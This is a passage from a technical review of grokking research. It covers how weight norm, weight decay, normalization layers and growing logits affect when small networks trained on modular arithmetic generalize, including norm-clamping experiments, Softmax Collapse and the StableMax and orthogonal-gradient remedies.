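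Some apparent effects of architecture in the study also depended on regularization. Four-layer MLPs with 256 neurons per layer all failed to generalize at a decay of 0.002, while two-layer ones mostly succeeded. With 512 neurons per layer, a decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate, four-layer MLPs all generalized, so depth alone did not prevent generalization. The better activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies, also changed with the settings. Under the first group of settings, networks with the smooth GELU function never generalized, while two of five with ReLU did. Under the second, all of them generalized, and those with GELU did so about four times as fast as those with ReLU.

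In these experiments, the strength of weight decay has a large effect on the delay. They cannot establish that decay works by lowering the norm, because changing the decay coefficient or the learning rate also changes much else about training.

### Is there a threshold norm?

Before the delay law, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* (2022) that generalization depends on the weight norm. According to the summary in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, they argued that networks generalize within a region of moderate weight norm, and that weight decay or smaller initial weights can bring a network into that region. With weight decay as the only regularizer, the time to reach that region is proportional to 1/λ.

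If networks generalize at a threshold weight norm, those trained in different ways should have similar norms when they generalize. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan, Luu and Phan found this for MLPs trained on addition modulo 59. The norm at generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. With a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalization sevenfold, but the norm at generalization stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

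However, the norm fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 at a decay of 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3. If the general rule required a particular norm, that norm should be the same at every decay strength.

Manir and Rupa also recorded norms, using the root mean square of the weights so that networks of different sizes were comparable. Five networks with a width of 512, including both MLPs and transformers, generalized at an average norm of 0.0219 (standard deviation 0.0032), but there was only one run of each kind. The lowest norm (0.0160) came from a transformer with a weight decay of 5, and the highest (0.0254) from a transformer with a decay of 1. An MLP with ReLU and one with GELU generalized at nearly the same norm, even though the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function changes how fast a network approaches the norm at which it generalizes,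 but not that norm itself. The GELU network had twice the decay, however, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in speed. A GELU network with the same decay as the ReLU one was 3.3 times as fast.

The norms of all these networks fell quickly and then levelled off, and the networks generalized near the bottom of the fall. Once a network's norm has levelled off, it will be nearly the same no matter when the network generalizes. Similar norms at generalization are therefore only weak evidence that the norm must fall to a threshold before a network can generalize.

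Kataria's measurements suggest that how fast the norm falls matters more than where it starts. In the 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at memorization had almost no correlation with the time to generalization (0.06), while networks whose norms fell faster generalized sooner. This agrees with the delay law, in which the delay is inversely proportional to the rate of decay but depends only logarithmically on the starting norm. But if the rate is an average over the whole delay, part of this relationship follows from how the rate is calculated. The norm fell by a broadly similar proportion in most runs, so a longer delay would itself mean a slower average fall.

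### Holding the norm fixed

Testing whether the norm itself matters requires changing it directly. Truong, Doan and colleagues did this in two-layer MLPs without normalization, trained on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 59. They first trained networks normally and measured a norm of 54.6 at generalization. They then trained new networks and, at every step after memorization, rescaled all the weights by a common factor to keep the total norm at a chosen value. The optimizer could still change the direction of the weights and how the norm was divided between layers.

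For each of 16 random seeds, every version of the experiment began with the same initial weights and training set and was identical up to the point of intervention. Any later difference must therefore come from the intervention. These are the median times to generalization at the lowest and highest of the four learning rates tested:

| Norm held at (multiple of natural value) | Norm | Median steps, η = 0.001 | Median steps, η = 0.008 |
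|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm the experimenters imposed, so none of these values is required, but the norm strongly affected how long generalization took. A finer sweep tested ten levels of ρ, the held norm as a multiple of its natural value. For ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, the time was closely proportional to e^(7.64ρ), so each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled it.

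At 1.30 the growth slowed. A few of the slowest runs in the table had not generalized when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so the figure of 27,925 is slightly too low. In a repeat with a much longer limit, all runs generalized, taking about 70% as long as the exponential predicts. Nobody has tested whether a network held at a far higher norm would eventually generalize.

The exponential also held for moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71, with exponents near 7.5 when the norm was measured relative to its natural value for each task. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 of the natural norm memorized the training set but did not generalize in the time allowed, which suggests that the rule holds only above some minimum norm. A one-layer attention network without normalization had a steeper exponent of about 15, and its median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 of the natural norm to 73,966 at 1.15. The same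 network with LayerNorm responded only weakly to changes in any one group of weights.

Rescaling the weights at every step does not by itself delay generalization, since networks held at exactly their natural norm generalized at about the normal time. Holding the norm low had the same effect as increasing the weight decay, so stronger regularization can explain the faster runs. But no decay strength that the experimenters tried kept the norm as high as they held it in the slow runs, so stronger regularization can't explain those.

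Changing the norm only once had little effect on how long the network took to generalize. When the experimenters rescaled the weights to between 0.70 and 1.30 of the natural norm and then let training continue freely, the median time varied by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 7.3 when they held the norm between 0.90 and 1.15. After a single rescaling, the optimizer soon returned the norm to its usual path. Starting with smaller weights failed to speed up generalization for the same reason. At least for this network, that is evidence against the version of Omnigrok in which small initial weights are enough to speed up generalization.

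### Why one law is logarithmic and the other exponential

The delay law and the clamp experiment describe different situations. The delay law describes how long weight decay takes to shrink the norm from one value to another. This time is logarithmic because decay removes a fixed fraction of the norm at each step. The clamp experiment keeps the norm from falling and measures how long the network takes to learn the rule at that norm. The exponential relationship it found is an empirical fit that nobody has derived from a theory of training.

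A network can generalize while its norm is still high, given enough time, so there is no threshold that the norm must fall below. But it learns the rule very slowly at a high norm and much faster at a low one. In ordinary training it therefore generalizes near the end of the fall in norm, which makes a threshold seem to exist.

This suggests another explanation for an earlier result. In the May paper, Truong and colleagues trained six networks in which they either froze the norm at the moment of memorization or switched off weight decay. None of the six generalized, while all three ordinary networks did, so they concluded that the norm must fall for a network to generalize. But they froze the norm at about 109, more than twice the norm of about 48 at which ordinary networks generalized. The clamp experiment suggests that a network held so high would need far longer than usual, so these networks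 may have failed only because training ended too soon.

The same intervention showed that the direction of the weights has to change. After memorization, the weight vector turned by about 47 degrees in the runs that generalized, but by only about 12 degrees in the six that did not. Shrinking all the weights of an unnormalized network by the same factor cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a lower norm can only help by making it easier for training to change the direction.

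The delay law, its May extension and the clamp experiment all come from Truong's group in Hanoi, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between results from separate groups would be.

### Evidence against the norm as the cause

Some networks generalize late without any fall in their norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* cites a 2024 study by Golechha, who found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at norms outside the expected range, in some cases without weight decay and with a rising norm. Notsawo and colleagues found a similar result for modular addition in their L1 experiments. They also found that greater depth alone can produce grokking without explicit regularization. These results make weight norm a poor general indicator of when a network will generalize. They are consistent with the clamp experiment, where networks also generalized without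 a falling norm.

A second objection is that two networks with the same norm can generalize at different speeds. Minegishi and colleagues (2023), whose work the same paper summarizes, took a network that had already generalized and extracted a sparse subnetwork, which keeps only some of the connections. This subnetwork learned faster than a dense network with the same norm. The speed must therefore depend on which connections a network has as well as on the total size of its weights. The subnetwork's connections may have carried information about the solution, since they came from a network that had already learned the rule.

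Lyle and colleagues (2025) proposed a different cause, the effective learning rate, meaning how far each step turns the weight vector. A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so holding the norm high also lowers the effective learning rate. They found that raising this rate speeds up the learning of useful features.

In the clamp experiment, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its natural value, a 53% increase, lowered the effective learning rate by about a third, but the time to generalization rose 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold, which should change the effective learning rate much more, shortened that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. The effective learning rate therefore cannot account for most of the delay in these networks.

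The size of the logits is a more likely explanation. The MLP in the clamp experiment has three layers of weights, so making all the weights 30% larger makes the logits roughly 2.2 times as large. Larger logits lower the loss on memorized examples, which leaves less gradient to change the network. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), Truong tested this by holding the norm fixed and dividing the logits by an adjustable constant, called a temperature. Under cross-entropy, the size of the logits accounted for most of the delay that a larger norm produces. On this view, the norm causes the delay mainly by enlarging the logits, so it should matter much less in a network where it doesn't affect their size.

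In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested whether the norm alone can explain a change in generalization. Howe trained one-layer transformers without LayerNorm on addition modulo 97 and added a second objective that rewarded similar hidden vectors for examples in the same group. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks generalized when the groups consisted of pairs with the same sum, compared with none of 20 when Howe assigned the groups at random.

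The second objective also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To separate the two effects, Howe recorded the norm at every epoch of 15 runs that used the correct groups. Howe then trained 15 matching networks on cross-entropy alone, forcing their norms to follow the recorded values. None of these networks generalized, although all ten ordinary networks, whose norms were free to fall, had.

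This result by itself supports the clamp experiment, since a network trained on cross-entropy alone at two to three times its usual norm should take far longer than 50,000 epochs to generalize. But networks with the second objective generalized at the same norms, which is evidence that the norm isn't the only cause. Howe therefore concludes that the exponential law applies only when training gives the network no additional information about the task's structure. Large logits don't fully explain the difference either, because both the correct and the random groups kept the networks from becoming overconfident, but only the networks with the correct groups generalized.

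Howe then kept the correct groups and prevented the norm from rising. All networks held at a norm of 45 generalized, at a median speed 8.6 times that of ordinary training. This partly confirms, from outside Truong's group, that a lower norm speeds up generalization, although Truong commented on a draft of Howe's paper. Two other methods kept the median norm at nearly the same level, 56 and 57, but one made generalization 6.6 times as fast as ordinary training and the other only 2.8 times. The first method forced the norm to follow its path in an ordinary run. The second weakened the additional objective whenever the norm rose too high, which also reduced the information about the task that the network received.

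## What normalization does to weight norm and weight decay

Circuit efficiency and the clamp experiment both concern networks in which larger weights produce larger logits. This is not true of a weight matrix directly before a normalization layer. Shrinking that matrix does not affect what the network computes, but it does affect how quickly training changes the weights' direction.

### Scale invariance

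Suppose that a weight matrix W multiplies an input x, and that RMSNorm acts on the result with every gain set to 1. Multiplying W by a positive number c multiplies both Wx and its root mean square by c, so c cancels:

RMSNorm(cWx) = cWx / (c · RMS(Wx)) = RMSNorm(Wx).

This property is called scale invariance. It also holds for LayerNorm, but in both cases only if every weight in the matrix grows by the same factor. Enlarging the weights of a single neuron raises that neuron's share of the vector, and normalization does not undo this. Batch normalization, an older method common in image networks, normalizes each neuron separately across a batch of examples, so each neuron's weights are scale-invariant on their own. Much of the theory comes from image networks that use batch normalization.

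If the loss L satisfies L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c, two facts about its gradient follow:

1. The gradient has no radial part. Changing c does not change the loss, so the derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 that derivative is the dot product of the gradient with W, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights.
2. The gradient shrinks as the weights grow. Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives c · ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W), so ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c.

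*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) gives a two-weight example, L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²), which depends only on the ratio of x to y. At (1, 1) its gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). At (2, 2) the gradient is (0.25, −0.25), half as large.

A step at right angles to a vector always makes the vector longer. For example, with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), which raises their squared norm from 2 to 2.5. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent can therefore only increase the norm of scale-invariant weights.

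### The effective learning rate

Because only the direction of these weights matters, the useful measure of a training step is the angle by which it turns them. In plain gradient descent the length of a step is the learning rate η times the gradient, and the gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖. For small steps, the angle is the step's length divided by ‖w‖, so it is proportional to

η / ‖w‖².

The effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², so halving the weight norm quadruples it. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, one step turns the weights by 2.9 degrees when they start at (1, 1) and by 11.3 degrees when they start at (0.5, 0.5).

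The gradient grows as the weights shrink, but Adam's rescaling cancels this growth, so its steps have roughly the same length at any weight norm. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖, and halving the norm only doubles it.

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that the weight decay penalty on scale-invariant weights cannot favor a simpler function, because shrinking the weights can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the network's outputs. Decay can still improve training, because without it the norm grows and the effective learning rate falls toward zero. Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalization. When the weights were rescaled to length 1 after every step, the strength of decay had almost no effect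 on test error, except at very high values.

*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) supports this with measurements from a larger image network. Without weight decay, the growing weight norm cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. In networks with batch normalization, weight decay's effect on the effective learning rate explained nearly all of its benefit for generalization.

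### Rotational equilibrium

Gradient steps lengthen scale-invariant weights and decay shortens them, so the norm settles where the two effects balance. For plain gradient descent with random batches, each step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm, where g is the gradient, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting the two equal gives (η‖g‖/‖w‖)² = 2ηλ. The expression in brackets is the angle of the step, so

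angle per step ≈ √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, typical values for image networks, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.57 degrees. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, because a layer with large gradients settles at a larger norm and so turns at the same speed as one with small gradients.

Van Laarhoven had already found that the norm settles in proportion to the fourth root of η/λ. That implies an effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ), which the paper misprints as √(η/λ). Li, Lyu and Arora named the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate and showed that the initial norm stops mattering after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). They trained an image network under five random schedules of learning rate and weight decay, then switched all five runs to the same settings. The runs converged to similar norms and accuracies, and all reached about 95% test accuracy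 after a final reduction in the learning rate.

Based on such results, Li and colleagues conjecture that after about 1/(ηλ) steps, the function a network computes, and not just its weight norm, no longer depends on its starting point. The norm-separation delay law has the same dependence on ηλ, but there the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the norm to a threshold. A grokking delay inversely proportional to ηλ therefore does not by itself show that weight decay works by penalizing large weights.

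Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the analysis to AdamW and other optimizers. For a scale-invariant vector of C weights under AdamW, they derive

norm ≈ √(ηC / 2λ),

angle per step ≈ √(2ηλ · (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)),

where β₁, usually 0.9, sets how much of its previous direction Adam carries over into each step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the weights turn by about 0.59 degrees per step. The squared norm, ηC/2λ, is the same floor at which the norm levelled off in the delay law's calculation for random updates. Doubling λ makes the weights turn 41% faster and lowers their norm by 29%. Doubling η makes them turn faster by the same amount but raises the norm by 41%, so a faster turn does not require smaller weights.

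The derivation treats the updates as a random walk driven by noise from random batches. The formula closely matched the measured rotation of scale-invariant layers in an image network and a small GPT-2 language model. However, many grokking experiments compute each step from the whole training set, so they have no batch noise.

Kosson and colleagues then removed decay and used an optimizer that holds each neuron's weight norm fixed and rotates the weights by the predicted angle. If decay helps mainly by controlling rotation, this should work as well as decay. On CIFAR-10, a small image network reached 92.2% accuracy with AdamW, 92.4% with controlled rotation and 91.1% without decay. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the losses were 3.18, 3.18 and 3.21, respectively. On a translation task, controlled rotation did far worse without tuning because the original decay had been too weak to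 bring the network to equilibrium. Adjusting the decay setting, which still determines the angle, closed the gap.

In *HyperTransfer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for scale-invariant networks, an ordinary optimizer and one that fixes the weight norm produce exactly the same sequence of weight directions, and so the same losses, if their effective learning rates and momentum match at every step. In a GPT-2-style model altered to be strictly scale-invariant, the two loss curves were nearly identical. The norm of such weights therefore affects training only through the step size. This complicates comparisons between optimizers, because the same schedule can give them different effective learning rates. When one schedule lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak, the effective learning rate fell to an average of 4.7% of its peak under the ordinary optimizer, but to 10% under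 the one with fixed norms.

### Where large weights still carry a penalty

In Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay favors the general rule because memorizing requires a larger weight norm to produce the same logits. Suppose that, in a layer directly before a normalization layer, one solution memorizes with a weight norm of 2 and another computes the rule with a norm of 1. Shrinking both norms to 0.1 leaves the outputs unchanged and makes the penalties equal, so memorizing no longer incurs a larger penalty. If the layer contains both solutions, decay shrinks them by the same fraction, so their proportions in the normalized vector stay the same.

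Most transformers are only partly scale-invariant, however, and the penalty still matters wherever the size of the weights affects the output. The clearest case is the unembedding, which comes after the last normalization layer. The hidden vector it receives has a fixed length apart from the gains, so larger logits require a larger unembedding, larger gains, or a hidden vector better aligned with the correct token's row. If one circuit reaches a cosine of 0.8 with that row and another only 0.4, the second needs a row twice as long for the same logit, which carries four times the penalty. Decay on the unembedding therefore penalizes poor alignment, which favors the general rule only if memorizing circuits produce less well-aligned vectors.

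A network can also enlarge its logits by raising the gains of its last layer. Van Laarhoven noted that these gains were the only parameters that a penalty could really regularize in a fully normalized network. But experimenters often exempt gains from decay, which Kosson and colleagues call good practice, and the network can then raise its logits without any penalty.

Other weights are not scale-invariant because their outputs are not normalized directly. Attention layers use query and key matrices to determine which positions to draw information from. In a standard Pre-LN transformer, the input to these matrices is normalized but their output is not, so doubling both matrices makes the attention scores four times as large. Some recent models also normalize the output, a step called QK-norm, which makes both matrices scale-invariant. Doubling one layer's output weights increases that layer's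 share of the residual stream, and the next normalization cancels the change only if everything else in the stream also doubles.

These exceptions can matter a lot. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a one-block transformer on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 117. Without LayerNorm, periodically rescaling the weights to their initial norm produced fast and consistent generalization, which ordinary training achieved only with strong weight decay. The same rescaling prevented generalization when the model had LayerNorm.

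Lyle and colleagues' explanation is that LayerNorm made the inputs to attention much larger, so each attention head concentrated almost entirely on a few positions and became hard to train. An ordinary network can correct this by shrinking its query and key matrices, but the rescaling prevented that. When they applied weight decay to the LayerNorm gains, which shrinks the inputs instead, the network generalized. The network therefore needed both a high effective learning rate and some way to reduce the scale of its attention scores.

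### Which norm matters in a transformer with LayerNorm

The total weight norm includes both weights whose size affects the output and weights whose size does not. Decay also affects the two groups differently. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), the same decay coefficient shrank two scale-invariant hidden layers much more than the output layer, which was not scale-invariant. When larger weights lower the loss, as they do in an output layer, the gradient counteracts decay.

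*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* compares a one-layer attention model with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total weight norm at generalization varied with the amount of training data. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.15 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 in the MLP without normalization. The norm of the unembedding varied much less, with a coefficient of 0.03 to 0.05 across amounts of data and 0.04 across a tenfold range of learning rates. Like the total norm in the MLP, it depended on the strength of weight decay and rose with the modulus.

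The experimenters also clamped the norms of separate groups of weights. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed generalization by a factor of at most about 2, and clamping a group earlier in the network had a comparable effect. Several norms together could still control the delay.

Clamping the unembedding had only a weak effect, which is surprising if the norm acts mainly through the size of the logits. The final LayerNorm's gains may have compensated. The experimenters applied decay only to weight matrices, so if the model had learned gains, as is standard, it could lower them to offset a larger unembedding. Clamping the unembedding and the final gains together would test this.

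Removing LayerNorm restored the exponential delay law. The natural norm at generalization was about 37, and 16 networks at each setting gave these median times:

| Norm held at (multiple of natural value) | Norm | Median steps to generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 31.4 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 36.9 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 42.4 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 44.3 | 99,920 |

Up to a multiple of 1.15, the exponent was 15.45, so each increase of 0.1 in the multiple made generalization take about 4.7 times as long, compared with about twice as long in the MLP. At 1.20, the networks generalized in 64% of the time the exponential predicts.

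Logit size could explain the difference in steepness. The longest path through a standard one-layer transformer passes through six weight matrices, from the embedding to the unembedding, while the MLP has only three. Enlarging all the weights by 15% would therefore multiply the logits by up to about 2.3 in the transformer and 1.5 in the MLP. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Weight decay after memorization

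If weight decay no longer penalizes the size of a memorizing circuit, it might stop helping once a normalized network has fitted its training data. Li (2026) argues in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that it does stop helping, because decay alone cannot change the direction of scale-invariant weights, and the gradient that could change it has almost vanished by then.

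Li's alternative penalizes the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Ordinary decay shrinks all of them by the same fraction, so a 10% reduction turns values of 3 and 1 into 2.7 and 0.9, and their ratio stays at 3. Li's penalty subtracts the same amount from each, so 3 and 1 might become 2.5 and 0.5. This eliminates the weaker directions first and changes what the network computes even if a normalization layer follows.

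In a two-layer transformer with RMSNorm and QK-norm, trained on 40% of the input pairs for addition modulo 97, this method brought test accuracy above 95% within 3,000 steps, while ordinary decay left it below 50%. But the strongest decay Li tried was 0.05, a twentieth of the value common in grokking experiments, so the result may show only that weak decay works slowly. Li also acknowledges that the result needs repeating with more random seeds.

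The argument also omits the effect of decay on the effective learning rate. As decay shrinks the weights, the remaining gradient changes their direction faster. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, show how this can improve generalization after a network has fitted its data. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves around a solution when the weights are rescaled to length 1. Gradient descent is stable only while the effective learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Once the gradient is small, decay shrinks the norm until the effective learning rate reaches this limit. The weights then oscillate, which gradually moves them toward flatter solutions that fit the data equally well.

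Lyu and colleagues proved this for full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate on a fully scale-invariant loss, and tested it on an image network. The network fitted its training set after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps its test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%, and after a period of instability it reached 84.3%. Removing either batch normalization or weight decay eliminated the late improvement. For linear regression with batch normalization, they showed that the same process leads to the solution with the smallest weight norm, which ordinary weight decay favors without normalization. Weight decay can therefore still remove a memorizing solution from a normalized network if that solution is sharper than the one that generalizes.

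The same process can also make training unstable. When Li, Lyu and Arora trained an image network on only 1,000 pictures, the loss repeatedly jumped from near zero to high values because decay kept shrinking the weights whenever the gradient was small. *Weight-norm Criticality* likewise attributes spikes in the loss to the combination of normalization and decay.

Weight decay still affects grokking in small transformers with LayerNorm. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer Pre-LN transformers on half the pairs in addition modulo 97. Almost none generalized with decay well below a threshold of 0.016, while 90–100% did with decay between 0.1 and 2.0. Increasing decay within that range reduced the time to generalization from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a decay of 10, all attention heads collapsed into the same pattern and the networks did not generalize.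 The lower threshold isn't fixed, and was about 0.008 in a second set of runs covering four arithmetic operations.

Verma also reduced the weight norm once during training, and all 19 of these networks still generalized. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* attributes the lack of effect to LayerNorm. But its own one-time rescaling also had little effect in an MLP without normalization, so Verma's result is weak evidence about LayerNorm's effect. The effect of decay strength is more informative but has at least two possible causes. Stronger decay raises the effective learning rate and also penalizes the unembedding and the query and key matrices, whose size still matters in a Pre-LN transformer. Separating these causes would require applying decay to one group of weights at a time while holding the effective learning rate of the others fixed.

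## Growing logits and hidden states after memorization

Normalization keeps the size of some weights from affecting a network's outputs, but the network can still enlarge its logits through the unembedding or the gains of the last normalization layer. Cross-entropy loss favors larger logits even after the network has answered every training question correctly. This growth can delay generalization, and if the logits grow large enough, rounding errors can stop learning altogether.

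### Why larger logits keep lowering the loss

Suppose that a network chooses among 113 answers, and that on one training question the correct answer has a logit of 6 and the other 112 have 0. Multiplying every logit by 2 or 4 changes none of the network's answers, but it greatly reduces the loss:

| Logits multiplied by | Correct logit | Probability of correct answer | Loss | Gradient on correct logit |
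|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 78.3% | 0.245 | −0.217 |
| 2 | 12 | 99.93% | 0.00069 | −0.00069 |
| 4 | 24 | 99.9999996% | 0.0000000042 | −0.0000000042 |

The gradient on the correct logit is the predicted probability minus 1, so it shrinks along with the loss. At four times the original scale, the gradient is about 50 million times smaller, so under plain gradient descent the example barely changes the weights any further.

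Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this process naive loss minimization. Write f(θ; x) for the logits that a network with weights θ gives for input x. A change d in the weights is naive loss minimization if it lowers the loss and, for some c greater than 1,

f(θ + d; x) = c · f(θ; x) for every input x.

Scaling up all the weights of a ReLU network without biases increases its logits without changing its predictions. In other networks, scaling up the last layer is usually enough. Prieto and colleagues found that once their MLPs and transformers had fitted the training data, the updates aligned closely with the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9.

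This growth is more likely on arithmetic tasks because networks memorize them easily. Prieto and colleagues made memorization harder by replacing the usual input format, which gives each number its own coordinate, with random 14-digit binary codes. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization.

Large logits can delay generalization even without rounding errors. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, holding the weight norm 15% higher lengthened the delay on addition modulo 59 from 3,500 steps to 12,425. Dividing the logits by 1.5 inside the loss, while keeping the higher norm, cut the delay to 4,525 steps and hardly changed the time to memorize. Truong estimates that restoring the original logit size removes 83% of the extra delay at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. The slow runs took about as long in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are much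 smaller, so rounding did not cause the delay. The result depends on using cross-entropy loss. With squared error, which penalizes logits that overshoot their targets, the higher norm less than doubled the time to generalization, and logit size did not account for the increase.

### Softmax Collapse

The softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. Prieto and colleagues showed that its rounding errors can eliminate the gradient on the correct answer, which they call Softmax Collapse. It happens in four steps:

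1. To avoid numbers too large to store, the software subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. The correct answer then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum.
2. The wrong answers together contribute a small amount s. In the last row of the table, s is 0.0000000042.
3. A 32-bit number has a precision of only about seven digits, so 1 + s rounds to exactly 1.
4. The computed probability of the correct answer is therefore 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit are 0.

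The wrong answers keep their tiny gradients, because the software calculates these without first adding them to 1.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) expresses the limit as a margin m, where s = e^(−m). Collapse begins at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in large-scale training), 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. The table's three rows have margins of 1.3, 7.3 and 19.3, so the second would collapse in bfloat16 and the third even in 32-bit arithmetic.

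Prieto and colleagues tested whether collapse prevents grokking by training MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy never improved. With more data, it began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse happened sooner in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. They also removed the gradient for the correct answers at epoch 6,000 from a network that was on course to generalize, and its test accuracy stopped improving too. This is direct evidence that losing this gradient is enough to stop generalization.

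### StableMax and the orthogonal gradient

Prieto and colleagues devised one remedy for the rounding error and another for the logit growth behind it. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

If the correct answer's logit is 24 and the other 112 logits are 0, StableMax gives the correct answer a probability of 25/137, or 18%, while softmax gives it almost 100%. The loss with StableMax is still 1.7, so a large gradient remains.

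With StableMax and no weight decay, the same kind of MLP grokked addition and multiplication modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the pairs. It also grokked sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few chosen bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones. With the ordinary softmax, none of these networks had done better than guessing on the test data. The weight norm rose substantially in the StableMax runs, which is further evidence that generalization doesn't require a falling norm. The output weights of the network trained on addition were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in a Fourier circuit.

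The second remedy, the orthogonal gradient, removes the part of the gradient g that lies along the current weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

For weights (3, 4) and a gradient of (1, 2), the part of the gradient along the weights is (1.32, 1.76), and the optimizer uses only the remainder, (−0.32, 0.24). For a weight matrix directly before a normalization layer, the gradient is already perpendicular to the weights, so the optimizer removes nothing.

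On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way without weight decay reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without memorizing first. On addition, an MLP generalized faster with the orthogonal gradient than with the best weight decay setting tried. Prieto and colleagues conclude that naive loss minimization causes the delay and that weight decay works mainly by opposing naive loss minimization. But the clamp experiment also stopped the total norm from growing, and networks held at their natural norm generalized no sooner than usual. The orthogonal gradient may therefore work partly because it acts from the start of training, while the logits are still small.

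Neither method consistently improved performance on ordinary tasks. StableMax reduced accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection from 69.3% to 65.9%. It also reduced how often a small language model's top five predictions included the correct word, from 60.5% to 51.9%. The orthogonal gradient reduced both scores by less than one percentage point and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 60.0% to 62.7%.

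### What remains after fixing the rounding error

StableMax changes the training objective as well as the rounding, so its success doesn't show that rounding was the only obstacle. Barron and colleagues isolated the rounding error by rewriting the softmax so that it never adds s to 1 before taking the logarithm. Their version is identical to the ordinary softmax in exact arithmetic.

Small transformers without LayerNorm, trained on addition modulo 31 in 32-bit arithmetic with a weight decay of 1, averaged 94.3% test accuracy with the standard softmax, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the corrected softmax. These differences are modest, and accuracy with the first two varied by about five points between seeds. The final margins differed much more, at about 18 for the corrected softmax and 3,200 for StableMax, so StableMax tolerates large logits but does not keep them small.

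The margin of 18 comes from a balance between weight decay and Adam. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. While the gradients are much larger than ε, the steps stay at their usual size and the logits keep growing. Once the gradients fall below ε, the steps shrink and weight decay can balance them. The gradients are roughly proportional to e^(−m), where m is the margin, so this happens at a margin of about log(1/ε), or 18.4. The standard 32-bit softmax collapses at 16.6, just before the network reaches that balance. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, according to Barron and colleagues, so collapse should not have affected their networks with weight decay.

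Without weight decay, the margins keep rising. In an MLP trained without decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97, test accuracy reached 61% with both the standard softmax and a version corrected for rounding errors. The standard softmax then collapsed and accuracy fell to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected version rose to 85%. Rounding errors had therefore kept the network from generalizing as well as it could without weight decay.

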